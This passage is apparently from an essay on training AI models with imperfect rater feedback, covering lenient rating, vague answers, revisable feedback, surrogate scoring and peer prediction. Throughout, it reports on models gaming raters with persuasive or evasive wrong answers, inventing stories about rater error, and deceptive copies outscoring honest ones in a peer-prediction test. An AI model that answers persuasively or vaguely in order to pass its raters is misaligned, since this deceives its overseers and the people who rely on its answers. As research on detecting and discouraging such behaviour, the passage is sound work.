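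Raters who penalize only definite errors penalize fewer right answers. In Christiano's example, a person looks briefly around a room, misses a hidden chair, and miscounts the chairs. If the model can explain where the hidden chair is, the rater only has to find the explanation plausible enough to withhold judgement. The model also doesn't have to guess the rater's wording, since all the correct wordings can be accepted. A commenter on Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* notes that an answer has many correct wordings, and that picking the one a person would use requires a good understanding of how that person thinks.

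If raters never confidently reject a right answer, a model that answers honestly has zero loss, whereas forcing raters to judge every answer can give honesty a higher loss than simulating the rater. But even without forced verdicts, many other policies do as well as honesty, so the objective resembles a loss that is proper but not strictly proper. Christiano acknowledges that his scheme would not penalize a model for inventing plausible stories about why the raters are wrong.

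He relies on other parts of training to favour honest answers among those that raters accept. The follow-up post found serious problems with these parts. One version requires the honest answer to match a simulated person's answer whenever that person should be able to understand the question. If the simulated person understands nothing, this requirement is satisfied even without any honest answers.

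Leniency can increase the persuasive answer's advantage over the plain one. Suppose raters now reject only what they are sure is wrong, so they accept 99% of right answers, 30% of plain wrong ones and 90% of persuasive wrong ones. They wrongly reject 1% of right answers instead of 5%. But the plain answer's chance of acceptance rises to 78% and the persuasive answer's to 94.5%, so the gap between them doubles from 8 to 16 percentage points.

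Vague answers do even better, because raters can rarely be sure that such answers are wrong. Liang and colleagues give the example "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases." They found that models evaded the truth on political topics mainly by using such weasel words. When they asked people to label answers as vague, empty or misleading, the labelers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. But whenever at least 80% of them agreed, an AI judge gave the same label. Raters who mark only clear cases may therefore be consistent, but they would let most evasive answers pass.

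With a short list of possible answers, a designer can penalize vagueness by dividing the credit for a response by the number of answers it names. In the running example, "A" is right half the time, "A or B" 80% of the time, and "A, B or C" always, so their average credits are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.33, and the most specific response does best. This doesn't work for ordinary prose, because nobody can count the possibilities that "may help in some cases" leaves open. A rater would have to judge how specific the response is, and could get that wrong too.

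Accepting doubtful answers also discards useful training data. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that plausible wrong answers are much more effective as negative examples than implausible ones, and that training on them makes a model better at telling them apart from right answers. Raters who penalize only definite errors would accept many plausible wrong answers.

Comparing answers can recover some of what is lost. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao and colleagues trained models on pairs in which both answers were wrong but one was less so. In tests with seven language models and eight datasets, the trained models gave less wrong and sometimes right answers, and were better calibrated. Language models also made the comparisons, at best 20.9% more accurately than guessing, so the method can work with quite unreliable preferences.

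A commenter on the follow-up post objects that comparisons may only move the problem from answers to judgements. The model could learn either to judge honestly or to predict human judgements, just as it could previously learn either to answer honestly or to predict human answers.

### Feedback that stays open to revision

In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Abram Demski argues that a system should treat no feedback as final and no loss function as exactly right. He writes that a designer means something like "good things are roughly in this direction", but the loss function turns this into "good things are precisely this". He wants raters to be able to state how unsure they are, and the system to be able to reinterpret old feedback when it learns more about the raters' biases.

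The mixing matrix illustrates Demski's point, since a mistake in it can mislead the learner just as a mistaken label can. Estimating the matrix requires another loss, which may also be wrong. Demski would have the system keep learning at every level, and carry lessons between levels because people can't give enough feedback on each one.

A rater can express doubt among the marked answers, but a learner usually treats the unmarked ones as certainly wrong. Suppose the even-handed rater leaves out the right answer 5% of the time and marks the two wrong ones instead. If the true probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, C is right in 2.6% of the cases marked {A, B}, but the candidate-sum loss treats it as impossible in all of them. A learner that gives C a 2.6% probability in these cases can still raise it if other evidence favours C.

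Demski lists requirements but gives no loss function that meets them. He says it is unclear how a system should update beliefs that are also used to judge one another. A system allowed to reinterpret its feedback could also explain away a correct rejection.

### Scoring without the truth

Another approach uses agreement among several raters to estimate how often they err. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, score a forecast against another person's report, using backward correction for that person's error rates. If those rates are right, the average score is the same as if the forecast were scored against the truth.

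To estimate the rates, let π be the share of answers that are right, a the chance that a rater accepts a right answer and b the chance that a rater accepts a wrong one. If three raters judge each answer independently, then

- one given rater accepts with frequency πa + (1 − π)b,
- two given raters both accept with frequency πa² + (1 − π)b²,
- all three accept with frequency πa³ + (1 − π)b³.

These three frequencies determine all three unknowns if the designer knows whether most answers are right. Without that fact, the designer could not tell honest raters from raters who call every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes using the method to score forecasts of whether scientific findings would replicate, since researchers can repeat only a small fraction of studies. The error rates came from the participants' own predictions.

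The method assumes that raters err independently and at the same rates on every question, which persuasive answers can easily violate. Suppose 60% of answers are right and each rater independently accepts 95% of them. Suppose also that 60% of the wrong answers fool every rater and the rest fool none. Solving the equations would give the following estimates.

| Quantity | True value | Estimate from agreement |
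|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right | 60% | 84% |
| Right answers that raters accept | 95% | 97% |
| Wrong answers that raters accept | 60% | 0.3% |

The raters accept the same misleading answers so often that the method counts those answers as correct. Adding more raters who are misled by the same answers wouldn't reveal the error.

Liu and Chen also assume that each person follows the same reporting strategy on every task. They prove that without this assumption, no score can make honesty strictly best against every strategy the others might use. A model that answers plainly when it knows the answer and persuasively when it doesn't violates this assumption.

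Peer prediction avoids estimating error rates. In the version that Qiu and colleagues use, one model answers a question, and its score depends on how much that answer helps a third model, the expert, to predict another participant's answer:

ln P(other's answer | this answer) − ln P(other's answer).

If the expert gave the other answer a probability of 0.2 beforehand and 0.6 afterwards, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. The idea is that a better-informed participant can predict a worse-informed one, but not the reverse. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The answer is 4, but most people say 3. Someone who knows the answer is 4 can guess that others will say 3, but someone who thinks it is 3 is unlikely to predict 4.

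Honest answers are then an equilibrium, provided that all participants start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. This means that no participant gains by lying if the others are honest. When beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if the group is large and varied enough. The theorems don't cover participants who coordinate their lies.

To test the method, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores. The second round restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on grades from a judge model with 7 billion parameters.

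The results depended heavily on the expert. The table gives the correlation between scores and correctness for answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct grading by a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, right answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. Across topics, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities. In another test, with four copies of one model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive copies scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest copies mostly still scored higher.

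Participants can also agree on something other than the truth without planning to. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, ask which US state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but a person paid for matching others may do better to say Florida. They also describe graders who judge an essay's quality correctly 70% of the time, its writing style 90% and its length 100%. Two such graders would agree 58% of the time about quality, 82% about style and 100% about length. Paying for agreement therefore favours reports about length, which in their example is unrelated to quality.

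Their remedy assumes that experts know what less expert people believe. A careful rater can report both a considered judgement and the impression a hasty reader would get, and is paid more for the information that is harder to obtain. This could reward a rater for recognising that a persuasive answer is wrong, but not if the answer fools every rater.
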